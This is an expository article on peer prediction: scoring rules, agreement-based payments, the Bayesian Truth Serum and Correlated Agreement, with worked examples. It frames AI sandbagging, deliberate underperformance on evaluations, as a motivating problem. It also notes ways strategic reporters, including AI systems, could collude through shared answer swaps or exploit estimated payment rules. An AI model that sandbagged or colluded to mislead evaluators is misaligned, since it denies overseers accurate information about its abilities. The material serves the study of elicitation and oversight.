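# Why asking many questions at once helps get honest answers from strategic reporters

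## Why is one question not enough to get an honest answer that cannot be checked?

Information elicitation without verification is a research area between economics and computer science. It concerns how to get honest answers when nobody can check them against the truth. Common examples include restaurant reviews on a website, opinions a journal collects on a manuscript, and grades that students in an online course give one another's essays. In each case, the people in charge can compare an answer only with other answers. There may be no objective fact to check, as with a restaurant's ambience, or the fact may be visible only to the person answering or come out years too late to matter.

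The *evaluator* asks the questions and scores or pays for the answers. The *reporter* is the person or AI system that answers, and may do so dishonestly if that pays more. With a single question, payments that make honesty worthwhile tend to make some shared dishonest answer even more profitable. A *batch*, meaning a set of questions whose answers are scored together, gives the evaluator more information.

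In AI systems, the worrying kind of dishonesty often looks like incompetence. *Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. It is selective if the system holds back on only some questions, and uniform if it holds back on all.

An evaluator who suspects dishonesty can try to deter it or detect it. Deterrence means setting the payments so that an honest answer is the reporter's best choice, so it works only on a reporter who responds to payments. Detection means searching the answers for patterns that an honest reporter would be unlikely to produce. It can work even if the reporter ignores the payments, but it requires some way to tell a lie from an ordinary mistake. The theory of peer prediction, which scores reporters against one another, is almost entirely about deterrence.

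### When the truth comes out later

A reporter's *signal* is what it privately believes or observes about the question, and its *report* is what it tells the evaluator. A *strategy* is a rule for what to report given each possible signal, possibly with some randomness. Honesty is the strategy of reporting the signal unchanged.

If the truth will eventually come out, the evaluator can get an honest answer from one reporter with one question, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and the evaluator pays her whatever probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she announces probability q for rain, her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises with q, so she does best to announce that rain is certain.

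Now suppose the evaluator pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead. Her expected score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q) to zero gives q = 0.7. Announcing her true belief, 0.7, gives her −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 for announcing 0.9 and −0.69 for announcing 0.5. The scores work as penalties because logarithms of probabilities are negative. A payment formula is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if stating one's true belief is the only way to maximise one's expected score.

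Other proper rules include the quadratic and spherical rules. The quadratic rule pays twice the probability placed on the event that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The spherical rule pays the probability placed on that event divided by the square root of that sum of squares. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it proper, so the evaluator can raise the stakes or turn penalties into positive payments without changing the incentive to report honestly.

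All of this needs an outcome to score against. Without one, the nearest substitute is what somebody else reports.

### Paying two reporters to agree

An example from Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, is small enough to follow by hand. Two reporters look at the same yes/no question, perhaps whether an image is violent, and each privately sees yes or no. Their signals tend to match but not always:

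| | Other reporter sees yes | Other reporter sees no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter sees yes** | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **Reporter sees no** | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Each reporter therefore sees yes with probability 0.55. A reporter who saw yes assigns probability 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73, to the other having seen yes too. A reporter who saw no assigns probability 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, to the other having seen no.

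The obvious scheme, called output agreement, pays each reporter 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ. If the other reporter is honest, a reporter who sees yes earns 0.73 on average by saying yes and 0.27 by saying no. A reporter who sees no earns 0.67 on average by saying no and 0.33 by saying yes. Each reporter therefore does best by being honest when the other is honest, so honesty by both is an *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no reporter can gain by changing only its own. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the general condition for two signals, which is that each signal must make it more likely than not that the other reporter received the same one.

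If both reporters are honest, each earns 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. But each earns 1.00 if both always say yes, because their reports always match. This is also an equilibrium, since a reporter who switched to no would earn nothing. Always saying yes is an *uninformed strategy*, one whose reports do not depend on the signal, so the evaluator learns nothing about the image.

When reporters are paid for agreeing with each other, honest reporting is often not an equilibrium. A buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is spotless still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement leads her to hide the bad experience. Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that schemes that pay for agreement always have an equilibrium in which both players report only what is common knowledge between them, meaning what both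 know, both know that both know, and so on. Their example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player might not know woodcocks.

### Scoring the forecast instead of the match

The founding paper of peer prediction repairs the eBay problem. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which *Management Science* published the following year, proposed to stop rewarding the match and to reward the forecast that a report implies. The method runs as follows:

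1. The reporter states only its signal.
2. The evaluator, who knows how the reporters' signals are related, works out by Bayes' rule what someone with that signal should expect another reporter to say.
3. The evaluator scores this implied forecast against what that other reporter, the *reference reporter*, does say, using a strictly proper scoring rule.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers like a good one 85 percent of the time and a bad one 45 percent of the time. A buyer who disliked the product still believes the next buyer will like it with probability 0.54, so if she were paid for agreement she would claim to have liked it. Under peer prediction, the evaluator converts a report of "disliked" into a forecast of 0.54 that the next buyer likes the product, and a report of "liked" into a forecast of 0.71. The first forecast matches her belief, so under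 the logarithmic rule she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. She can report a minority experience without expecting the majority to share it, and she never has to calculate a probability herself.

If the reference reporter is honest, the probabilities of its possible reports depend on the first reporter's signal. A strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score only for the true probabilities, and the evaluator enters those only if the first reporter reports its true signal. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, which means that a reporter who alone departs from it expects a strictly lower score.

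The method depends heavily on its assumptions. Reporters must be risk-neutral, meaning that they maximize their expected payment. Different signals must lead to different expectations about the reference reporter. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance, and in their model it fails only by numerical coincidence. The evaluator must also have full knowledge of the *common prior*, the shared starting beliefs about product quality and how quality produces signals (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021, *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes the underlying model as a most simplistic one, in which everyone starts with the same beliefs and then receives a single noisy signal.

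Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a reporter may shade her report if she knows something beyond her own opinion. For example, an economist on a grant panel may have an opinion of a proposal and also a hunch about how the computer scientists on the panel will see it. The evaluator's forecast leaves out the hunch, so she may shade her report to pull the forecast towards what she expects. They suggest asking for the additional information separately, or choosing the questions so that nothing else the reporter knows helps to predict the other reporters' answers.

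Even with every assumption in place, the trouble with unanimous answers remains. Applying the logarithmic version to the yes/no example gives these average payments:

| What both reporters do | Payment for agreement | Peer prediction, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | −0.61 |
| Always say yes | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Always say no | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| Swap yes and no | 0.70 | −0.62 |

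The strategies in all four rows are equilibria under both payment schemes. The last row is a *relabelling strategy*, in which reporters consistently swap the answers. Anyone who knows about the swap can still recover all the information. This strategy pays slightly less than honesty under peer prediction. The two strategies in which everyone always gives the same answer pay more than honesty under both schemes, because a constant answer is easier to predict than an honest one.

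### How general the problem is

Changing the payment formula does not solve the problem when there are two possible signals, the reporter submits only its signal, and its payment depends on one other report. Under these conditions, every payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has at least one lying equilibrium with a higher expected payment. Jurca and Faltings established this result in *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) and restated it in this form in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009).

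In the yes/no example, let A be what a reporter gains by saying yes instead of no when the other says yes, and let B be what it gains by saying no instead of yes when the other says no. For honesty to be the better choice, 0.73A must exceed 0.27B after a yes signal, and 0.67B must exceed 0.33A after a no signal. B must therefore lie between about 0.5A and 2.7A, which requires both A and B to be positive. But if A is positive, yes is the best reply to a reporter who is certain to say yes, so "always yes" is an equilibrium. A positive B makes "always no" an equilibrium for the same reason. Honest reporters also sometimes disagree, and a reporter who disagrees gets less than it would have by matching the other report. The average payment for honesty is therefore lower than 0.55 times the payment for a matched yes plus 0.45 times the payment for a matched no. Since a weighted average of two numbers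 cannot exceed the larger one, at least one of the unanimous answers pays strictly more than honesty. The same argument works for any numbers in which one reporter's yes makes the other's yes more likely.

Agreeing to lie can pay much more than honesty. In an example from the 2009 paper, a customer rates a plumber. A bad rating that matches another customer's bad rating earns $2.62, a matched good rating earns $1.54, and a mismatch earns nothing. If the other customer is honest, honesty pays about a dollar more than lying, whatever the customer experienced. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average. If they all agreed to call every plumber bad, they would earn $2.62 each time, and even agreeing to call every plumber good would earn them $1.54.

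Waggoner and Chen proved a result that is weaker in one respect but broader in another. It covers essentially any scheme without verification, whatever the number of signals or reporters and whatever the reports contain. They showed that an equilibrium in uninformed strategies, where reporters ignore their signals, exists exactly when the game has an equilibrium with the signals removed and only the reports and payments left. This is because if everyone else ignores their signals, a reporter's own signal does not help predict the others' reports, so the reporter may as well ignore it too. With finitely many reporters and possible reports, Nash's theorem guarantees such an equilibrium, though the reporters may have to randomise.

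The theorem shows only that uninformative equilibria exist, and reporters may earn a great deal or almost nothing in them. A designer therefore cannot eliminate these equilibria, however many questions are asked, but may be able to make them unattractive. The next section explains how batches of questions do this.

A companion theorem in the same paper shows that no scheme can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every possible pattern of information. Waggoner and Chen show this with a case in which one reporter is well informed and the others know only the shared starting beliefs. The others then report the same way whatever happens, so the informed reporter's best reply is the same for every signal, and no payment based on the reports can make the true report strictly best for each one. This is why every scheme in this field comes with assumptions about how signals are related.

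It is less clear whether real people reach the lucrative equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues describe the experimental literature as divided, citing Gao and colleagues (2014) as compelling evidence that the problem matters and Faltings and colleagues (2014) as a study in which it did not appear. The Faltings study offered participants many possible signals, which makes it harder to coordinate on a common answer. Field data are ambiguous too. Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, mention that 99.1 percent of feedback on eBay was positive. This could reflect an equilibrium in which everybody always reports a good experience, a market in which most sellers behave well, or buyers' fear of retaliation for a bad rating.

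### Ways out that keep to one question

Each of the negative results has conditions, and researchers have found escapes by relaxing them.

With at least four reporters on the same question, Jurca and Faltings can stop rewarding unanimity. Their 2009 scheme pays a reporter when all but one of the others give the same report. For the plumber with four customers, a bad rating earns $12.37 if exactly two of the other three ratings are bad, and a good rating earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are good. If everyone else says "good", saying "good" earns nothing and saying "bad" earns a token amount, so each reporter gains by breaking from the conspiracy. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium in which all reporters use the same non-random strategy.

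That guarantee does not cover randomised strategies or coalitions whose members play different roles. Jurca and Faltings show that no scheme can stop collusion if all the reporters can coordinate and pay one another, since they will choose whatever reports bring in the most money. The evaluator must still know the prior. The scheme is also more expensive. By their figures, an honest report costs about $1.82 on average, against about $1.30 under a less strict scheme in which lying equilibria may survive but do not leave everyone better off.

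Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, classified all the equilibria of the Miller scheme for two signals. By slightly modifying the framework, they could, in general, make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other, including the uninformative ones. Shnayder and colleagues note that this requires a known model of the signals and reports from a large number of people.

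Any such adjustment is limited if the evaluator does not know the prior. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves, for a large class of schemes, that honesty can never pay strictly more than certain equilibria in which everyone relabels the signals in the same way. An evaluator who does not know how common "yes" should be cannot tell an honest population from one that has swapped its answers. The paper also constructs a scheme in which honesty pays the same as relabelling and strictly more than every other equilibrium in which all reporters use the same strategy.

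*Trusted reports.* The evaluator can sometimes compare a report with one from an independent inspector. Jurca and Faltings studied how often this must happen to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In the yes/no example, suppose the evaluator pays simply for agreement and uses an honest inspector's report in a share q of comparisons. Always saying yes then earns 0.55q + (1 − q), which is less than the 0.70 from honest reporting only when q exceeds two thirds. An evaluator who can arrange that many inspections hardly has the problem of answers that cannot be checked, though better payment formulas can work with fewer.

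*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the most influential way around this problem, the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks each respondent for their own answer and for a forecast of what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts.

The information score rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who gave the answer and the geometric average of the forecasts of that share. If 20 percent give an answer for which the average forecast was 10 percent, each of them scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the other 80 percent give an answer for which the average forecast was 90 percent, each of them scores −0.12, so a minority opinion can score higher than the popular one. The prediction score rewards forecasts that are close to the actual shares, and the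 evaluator chooses how much weight to give it.

Honesty raises a reporter's expected score because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about the views of others. In the yes/no example, a reporter who saw yes expects 73 percent of the others to see yes, while one who saw no expects only 33 percent. The reporter who saw yes therefore thinks that the lower forecasts will make the average forecast too low, and that yes will be surprisingly common. For the same reason, a reporter who saw no expects no to be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that honest answers maximise the expected score even for respondents who believe they are in the minority, and that the evaluator can compute the score without knowing the prior.

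The serum also removes most of the advantage of unanimous answers. If everyone says yes and forecasts that everyone will, the share and the forecast are both 100 percent, so the information score is ln 1 = 0 and the prediction score is also zero. Among honest respondents, the average information score is positive whenever their forecasts miss the actual shares. Their average prediction score is the negative of that amount, multiplied by the prediction score's weight. If that weight is between zero and one, the honest group therefore has a higher average total score than the unanimous group. The 2005 theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only schemes in which a reporter submits only a signal.

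The serum requires respondents to give forecasts as well as answers. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such schemes will catch on, because interfaces for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. Respondents must also share a common prior, though the evaluator need not know it. According to Zheng and colleagues, respondents' signals must be symmetric, so that it makes no difference who received which, and independent of one another once the underlying state of the world is fixed. Prelec's theorem is for large populations, but Witkowski and Parkes later built a version for yes/no questions that works with as few as three respondents. That version still relies on forecasts and a common prior.

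Zheng and colleagues note that several later single-question designs work under more general assumptions about how signals are related. Far fewer guarantee that uninformative equilibria pay less than honesty. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a market scoring rule, under which reporters take turns revising a shared forecast and earn nothing if they add no information. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies it must, but it pays everyone after the first reporter zero, which is less than honesty pays. The paper names only one earlier single-question mechanism with that guarantee, Schoenebeck and Yu's Differential Peer Prediction (2020).

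### What the reporter is supposed to care about

Nearly all these results assume, as Shnayder and colleagues state explicitly, that a reporter's satisfaction rises in proportion to its payment and that the reports affect it in no other way. This rules out a diner who gives a restaurant a bad review to keep it uncrowded, or a friend of the owner who praises it. The payment can be money, points, grades or privileges, as long as the reporter values them in proportion to their amount.

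Miller and colleagues allow for outside interests up to a known size, because the evaluator can multiply every payment until the reward for honesty outweighs them. Under the logarithmic rule in the yes/no example, a reporter who has seen yes loses only 0.32 by saying no. If the reporter has an outside interest worth 10 in getting a "no" on the record, the evaluator must scale all payments up about 31 times. The evaluator must also know how large the interest is, since that multiplier would be too small if the interest were worth 1,000. A sandbagging AI system has this sort of outside interest, because what it stands to gain depends on what the evaluator does after reading the answer.

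## How do extra questions make honest answers pay best?

Two reporters who always say yes give matching answers whether they are asked about the same image or different ones. Honest reporters match more often when they look at the same image, because only a shared image gives them something in common to report. An evaluator with a batch of questions can measure both rates of matching and pay for the difference, so reporters who always say yes earn nothing.

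Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this idea into a payment rule for yes/no questions. Their examples include online workers who flag adult content and students who grade one another's assignments. They were as concerned about laziness as about lying, since a worker can avoid the effort of looking at images by declaring them all clean. In their model, reporters judge correctly more than half the time if they make an effort, but do no better than chance if they don't.

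### The payment rule

In its simplest form the rule needs two reporters and three questions:

1. The evaluator gives each reporter at least two questions, in an order shuffled separately for each, with at least one question in common.
2. The evaluator secretly picks a shared question at random as the *bonus question*.
3. The evaluator also picks two *penalty questions*, one that the first reporter answered and a different one that the second reporter answered.
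4. Each reporter gains 1 if the two answers to the bonus question match. Each loses 1 if the first reporter's answer to its penalty question matches the second reporter's answer to the other penalty question.

Suppose both reporters label images A, B and C. The evaluator picks A as the bonus question and, for the penalty, compares the first reporter's answer on B with the second reporter's answer on C. If both said yes to A, and the first said no to B while the second said yes to C, each earns 1. If both said yes to everything, each gains 1 for matching on A and loses 1 because their penalty answers also match. The two penalty answers must be about different images, because answers about the same image would match for the reason the evaluator wants to reward.

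Dasgupta and Ghosh also let the evaluator use many penalty answers from each reporter. The evaluator then calculates how often each reporter says yes and subtracts the rate at which two reporters would agree if they answered independently at those frequencies. This leaves the expected payment unchanged. Shnayder and colleagues point out that averaging over many penalty pairs makes the actual payments less variable.

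The roles in step 2 must stay secret. If the reporters knew them in advance, they could earn 1 every time without looking at anything, by both saying yes to the bonus question and giving opposite answers to the penalty questions. The rule also needs *interchangeable questions*, which look alike before anyone answers them and whose signals are independent draws from one distribution. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when such questions are shuffled, a reporter gains nothing by varying its strategy from one question to the next, because it would earn the same on average by applying the average of those strategies throughout. Their proof does not cover reporters who read the whole batch before choosing any answer, or who coordinate on an irrelevant feature of a question that both can see. Later sections deal with both cases.

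### What honesty and its rivals earn

The *Delta matrix* records how much more often two signals occur together than chance would produce. Its entry for signals i and j is the probability that the first reporter sees i and the second sees j on the same question, minus the product of the two separate probabilities:

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

In the yes/no example from the previous section, both reporters see yes with probability 0.40, and each sees yes with probability 0.55. The yes–yes entry is therefore 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0975. The full matrix is:

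| | Other reporter sees yes | Other reporter sees no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter sees yes** | 0.0975 | −0.0975 |
| **Reporter sees no** | −0.0975 | 0.0975 |

The expected payment for a bonus question is the sum of the entries for all pairs of signals that lead to matching reports. Honest reporters match on yes–yes and no–no, so they earn 0.0975 + 0.0975 = 0.195. The same figure comes from comparing the two rates of matching directly:

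| What the reporters do | Match on the bonus question | Match on the penalty questions | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says yes | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other swaps yes and no | 0.300 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both swap yes and no | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

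Every row and every column of a Delta matrix sums to zero. A reporter who always says yes matches the other reporter's yes whatever its own signal was, so its expected payment is the sum of a whole column, which is zero. Tossing a coin also earns zero on average for the same reason, even if the coin has the right bias. Always saying yes is still an equilibrium, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem requires, but it now pays less than honesty. Jurca and Faltings's theorem that some lying equilibrium must pay more does not apply, because it assumes that the payment depends on a single question.

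The subtraction also gives the dissatisfied buyer from the previous section, who would hide her bad experience if she were paid for agreement, a reason to report it. Suppose she rates a batch of unrelated products with the same odds as before, and each of her answers serves once as a bonus answer and once as a penalty answer. Buyers like 65 percent of these products. If she dislikes one but says "liked", she matches the next buyer of that product with probability 0.54 and the buyer of another product with probability 0.65, for a net loss of 0.11. If she says "disliked", the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.35, for a net gain of 0.11. The payment depends on how much her bad experience raises the probability that the next buyer also dislikes the product, here from 0.35 to 0.46, even though that buyer is still more likely to like it.

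Miller and colleagues' method could also make her honest, but the evaluator had to know the whole common prior. Here the evaluator needs to know only that the reporters' signals are positively correlated and a rough bound on how lopsided the answers are. The bound matters because the payment shrinks when nearly every question has the same answer. If reporters judge correctly 80 percent of the time and half of the images are violent, honest reporters agree on 68 percent of the bonus questions, against 50 percent by chance, and earn 0.18. If one image in a hundred is violent, they still agree 68 percent of the time, but chance accounts for almost all of that agreement and they earn 0.007. The evaluator would have to pay about 25 times as much per point to make looking at the images equally worthwhile.

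### Why no other strategy earns more

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof allows reporters to differ in accuracy but assumes that they treat all questions alike. Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to questions with any number of possible answers and found a much shorter proof.

Suppose the Delta matrix is positive on the diagonal and negative everywhere else. Seeing a signal then makes the other reporter more likely to have seen the same signal and less likely to have seen any other. Shnayder and colleagues call such questions *categorical*. The expected payment is the sum of the matrix entries for the signal pairs that lead to matching reports, so the reporters' strategies determine which entries are included. Honest reports match exactly when the signals do, so the sum includes every diagonal entry and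 no others. Since these are all the positive entries in the matrix, no other non-random strategies can earn more. Randomized strategies earn an average of what non-random ones earn, so they cannot do better either.

Joint honesty pays the two reporters strictly more than any other joint behaviour, except that a shared relabelling, in which both use the same rule and give each signal its own report, can tie. A payment rule with this property is called *strongly truthful*. If the reporters report some signal differently from each other, they lose its positive entry on the diagonal. If they follow the same rule but it gives two signals the same report, they pick up a negative entry.

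With two possible signals, any positive correlation makes the questions categorical, so the proof covers every case that Dasgupta and Ghosh considered. With more signals, the condition is harder to meet. Shnayder and colleagues expect it to hold when people say whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but not when they choose among a thousand finely divided image labels, because when one person sees an ape, another is more likely than usual to say "monkey".

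### The tie between honesty and swapped answers

Two reporters who both swap yes and no earn 0.195, exactly what they would earn by being honest. But an evaluator who does not know about the swap will read every answer as its opposite.

The reports alone still cannot reveal the swap, however the evaluator scores them. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, note that it can be enough to also know which of the two signals is more common. In the example, an evaluator who knew that yes was the more common signal would become suspicious if 55 percent of the reports were no.

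Dasgupta and Ghosh regard the shared swap as unnatural and risky. The example shows the risk, since a reporter who swaps while the other stays honest gets −0.195. Shnayder and colleagues add that a swap takes coordination and earns the reporters nothing extra. Both arguments assume that reporters care only about the payment. Reporters who also want the evaluator to be wrong would have a reason to coordinate, and swapping together would not lower their payment.

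If a few reporters are always honest, the rest earn less by swapping than they would if everyone were honest. Suppose a share ε of the possible peers always reports honestly and is as accurate as everyone else. If all the others swap, each of them earns (1 − 2ε) × 0.195. With a tenth of the peers honest, that is 0.156, compared with 0.195 if everyone were honest. Swapping still remains an equilibrium until honest peers make up half of the pool.

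Dasgupta and Ghosh show that any share of trusted reporters is enough to deter lazy answers, even if the evaluator doesn't know who they are. If everybody else always says yes, a reporter who begins to answer honestly earns 0.195 when its peer is trusted and 0 otherwise, so it gains on average. Plain agreement, by contrast, needed an inspector in more than two thirds of the comparisons. The average gain from starting to answer honestly is ε × 0.195, where ε is the share of trusted reporters. When they are rare, this gain is small, and the evaluator has to scale up all the payments until it outweighs the effort.

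Feng and colleagues also asked whether reporters who learn by trial and error would come to answer honestly. They studied pairs who answer a long series of yes/no questions and adjust their strategies in response to the payments. If each reporter's choices depend only on the total that each strategy would have earned so far, and sufficiently favour the strategy that is ahead, the pair settles with probability one on either honesty or the shared swap. Assuming only that each reporter does about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight is not enough. Feng and colleagues show that, for any payment rule that uses a fixed number of past rounds, two such reporters may never settle on either. Their proof uses a pair who agree in advance on a sequence of answers unrelated to what they see.

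### Why graded scales break the rule

A marker who thinks an essay deserves one point out of five considers another marker more likely than usual to give it one point, but also more likely than usual to give it two. Neighbouring grades are positively correlated, so the questions are not categorical.

A small invented example shows the damage. Two markers grade essays as weak, fair or strong. Each gives the grades weak and fair 30 percent of the time and strong 40 percent of the time, and their Delta matrix is:

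| | Other marker: weak | Other marker: fair | Other marker: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| **Fair** | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| **Strong** | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honest markers earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.24. If both call every fair essay weak, they also match when one thinks "weak" and the other thinks "fair". This adds the two entries of 0.02, raising the payment to 0.28. A marker who merged the grades alone would earn only 0.21, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But both markers earn more if they agree to merge the grades, and the evaluator then can't tell a weak essay from a fair one.

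Shnayder and colleagues prove that the rule is not strongly truthful when a symmetric Delta matrix fails the categorical condition. If two different signals are positively correlated, reporters gain by merging them. If a signal is negatively correlated with itself, it must be positively correlated with some other signal, because its row in the matrix sums to zero, and reporters can merge those two.

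To find out how often this happens, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from a large provider of online courses. The assessments covered students' answers to 104 questions in 17 courses, with more than 100 submissions for each question. The grading scales had at most five options, and most often three. One question, for example, had markers choose between "not much of a style", "a communicative style" and "a strong and flowing style" to describe a piece of writing. The researchers estimated a separate Delta matrix for each question. The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of the questions with more. On average, the matrices for the longer scales had a band of positive entries around the diagonal, as expected if markers often differ by a single grade.

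These estimates assume that the grades students gave fairly reflect what they thought, as Shnayder and colleagues openly state. Only an unusual kind of misreporting would produce that band by accident, though, and ordered scales are very common. The original rule is therefore best kept for yes/no questions and for labels that people seldom confuse.

### Correlated Agreement

Shnayder and colleagues fixed the rule by changing what counts as a match. In their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, the evaluator picks bonus and penalty questions as before, but two reports match whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. For the essays, "weak" and "fair" match each other as well as themselves, while "strong" matches only "strong". The evaluator needs to know which entries are positive, but not their sizes, and can estimate the signs from the reports if there are enough of them. Reporters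 may also differ in accuracy, as long as the signs are the same for every pair of reporters.

Honest reporters now match exactly when their pair of signals has a positive entry, so their payment is the sum of all the positive entries, which is the most any strategies can earn. In the essay example this is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.28, which the markers could previously get only by merging. If a reporter ignores its signal, the payment is still a sum of whole columns, which is zero. The mechanism is therefore *informed truthful*, which means that no joint behaviour pays more than honesty and every uninformed strategy pays strictly less. This holds for any pattern of correlation among interchangeable questions.

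Informed truthfulness is weaker than strong truthfulness because some strategies that lose information can tie with honesty. In the essay example, "weak" and "fair" match exactly the same reports. The markers earn 0.28 whether they distinguish the two grades or merge them, and one marker could swap the two grades while the other stayed honest and lose nothing. Zheng and colleagues state that honesty is the only best reply to an honest peer if no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical.

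Longer scales often meet this condition. If each of five grades correlates positively only with itself and its immediate neighbours, grade one correlates positively with one and two, and grade two with one, two and three. Two markers who reported every two as a one would lose the payment that honest reports earn when one marker sees a two and the other a three. Fewer shared relabellings also tie with honesty. Reversing the scale still ties because neighbouring grades stay neighbours, but swapping one and three does not. In the peer-grading data, about half of the 104 questions had no two grades with the same pattern of signs.

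Shnayder and colleagues do not think the remaining ties matter much, because reporters do strictly better by making an effort and, once they have formed an opinion, gain nothing by misstating it. That is a reasonable answer to laziness, but it is less reassuring if a reporter has an outside interest in the result. When two reports would earn the same grade, even a tiny preference is enough to decide which one the reporter gives.

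A better choice of scores would not remove these ties in general. If the evaluator uses only the signs of the Delta matrix and no entry is exactly zero, Correlated Agreement is strongly truthful wherever any payment rule of this kind is. Knowing the exact entries does not always help either. Shnayder and colleagues describe a family of distributions over three signals, including the one in the essay example, for which no table of scores is strongly truthful. To make honesty pay more than a one-sided swap of "weak" and "fair", the evaluator must pay more in total for exact matches between those grades than for near misses. But two markers who merge the grades turn every near miss into an exact match. If exact matches pay more, at least one way of merging, either calling everything weak or calling everything fair, pays more than honesty.

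This result covers only rules that compare a bonus question with a pair of penalty questions. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) lists other kinds of rules that recover strong truthfulness, including one by Kong and Schoenebeck that bases pay on a measure of the information two sets of reports share. These rules use the batch of questions differently, and the next section covers how many questions they need.

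Participants can exploit the payment rule if the evaluator estimates the signs from their reports. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) studies payments to participants who train a shared AI model without pooling their data. In a small example from the paper, two participants have the same signals on six yes/no questions, and one of them swaps every answer. Opposite answers then go together in the estimated Delta matrix, so the evaluator counts them as matches and pays the swapper in full. With a fixed table of signs, a lone swapper would have lost money. In an experiment, a participant who reversed the direction of its model updates reduced the model's accuracy and still collected its full reward.

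When Witt and colleagues went back to the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, under which only identical answers match, the dishonest participant's reward fell. They also show that when the two possible answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, honest participants keep their incentive as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious. This protection requires the categorical condition, which they meet by first converting the participants' updates into plus and minus signs.

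### Reporters who dislike risk and questions that differ

These guarantees concern the average payment. In the yes/no example, a single bonus question pays an honest pair 1 with probability 0.35, 0 with probability 0.50 and −1 with probability 0.15, while a pair that always says yes always gets 0. A reporter who dislikes losses much more than it likes gains may prefer the certain 0.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is general. Student graders, for example, may care more about their final letter grade than about the points, and evaluators often pay a bonus only for scores above some threshold. In a version of Correlated Agreement with two questions, an honest reporter sometimes gets the lowest possible score, while one who gives the same answer twice never does. A reporter who badly needs to avoid the lowest score will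 therefore ignore the signal.

One remedy is to convert the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. The reporter then either wins or doesn't, so any reporter who wants the prize does best by maximising its expected score. But a single lottery loses most of the information in the batch about how hard the reporter worked. Zhang and colleagues recover some of that information by splitting the batch into groups and holding a lottery for each.

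Another scheme for yes/no questions is called enforced agreement. The evaluator decides in advance how many yes and no answers to count from each reporter. If a reporter gives too many of one answer, the evaluator switches a random selection of the surplus to the other, then pays reporters for agreeing. Saying the popular answer too often therefore no longer helps. If the signals are positively correlated, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, so it is the best choice for every reporter who prefers a higher score. This stronger guarantee fails when there are more than two possible answers.

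Even for reporters who care only about their average payment, the reward for effort can be small. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, compared several mechanisms for peer grading and found a fairly low gain from effort under all of them, because graders often disagree. Correlated Agreement had the least variable payments.

A more basic problem comes up when the questions are not interchangeable. People who describe a restaurant on a maps platform may be asked whether it is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in. The chance of matching on two of these questions is a poor guide to the chance of matching on the third. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives a case with three different questions in which Correlated Agreement punishes honesty, even though the evaluator uses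 the correct table of signs for each bonus question. Two honest reporters lose about 0.08 per bonus question on average. If one of them switches to always saying no, the average payment rises to about 0.15.

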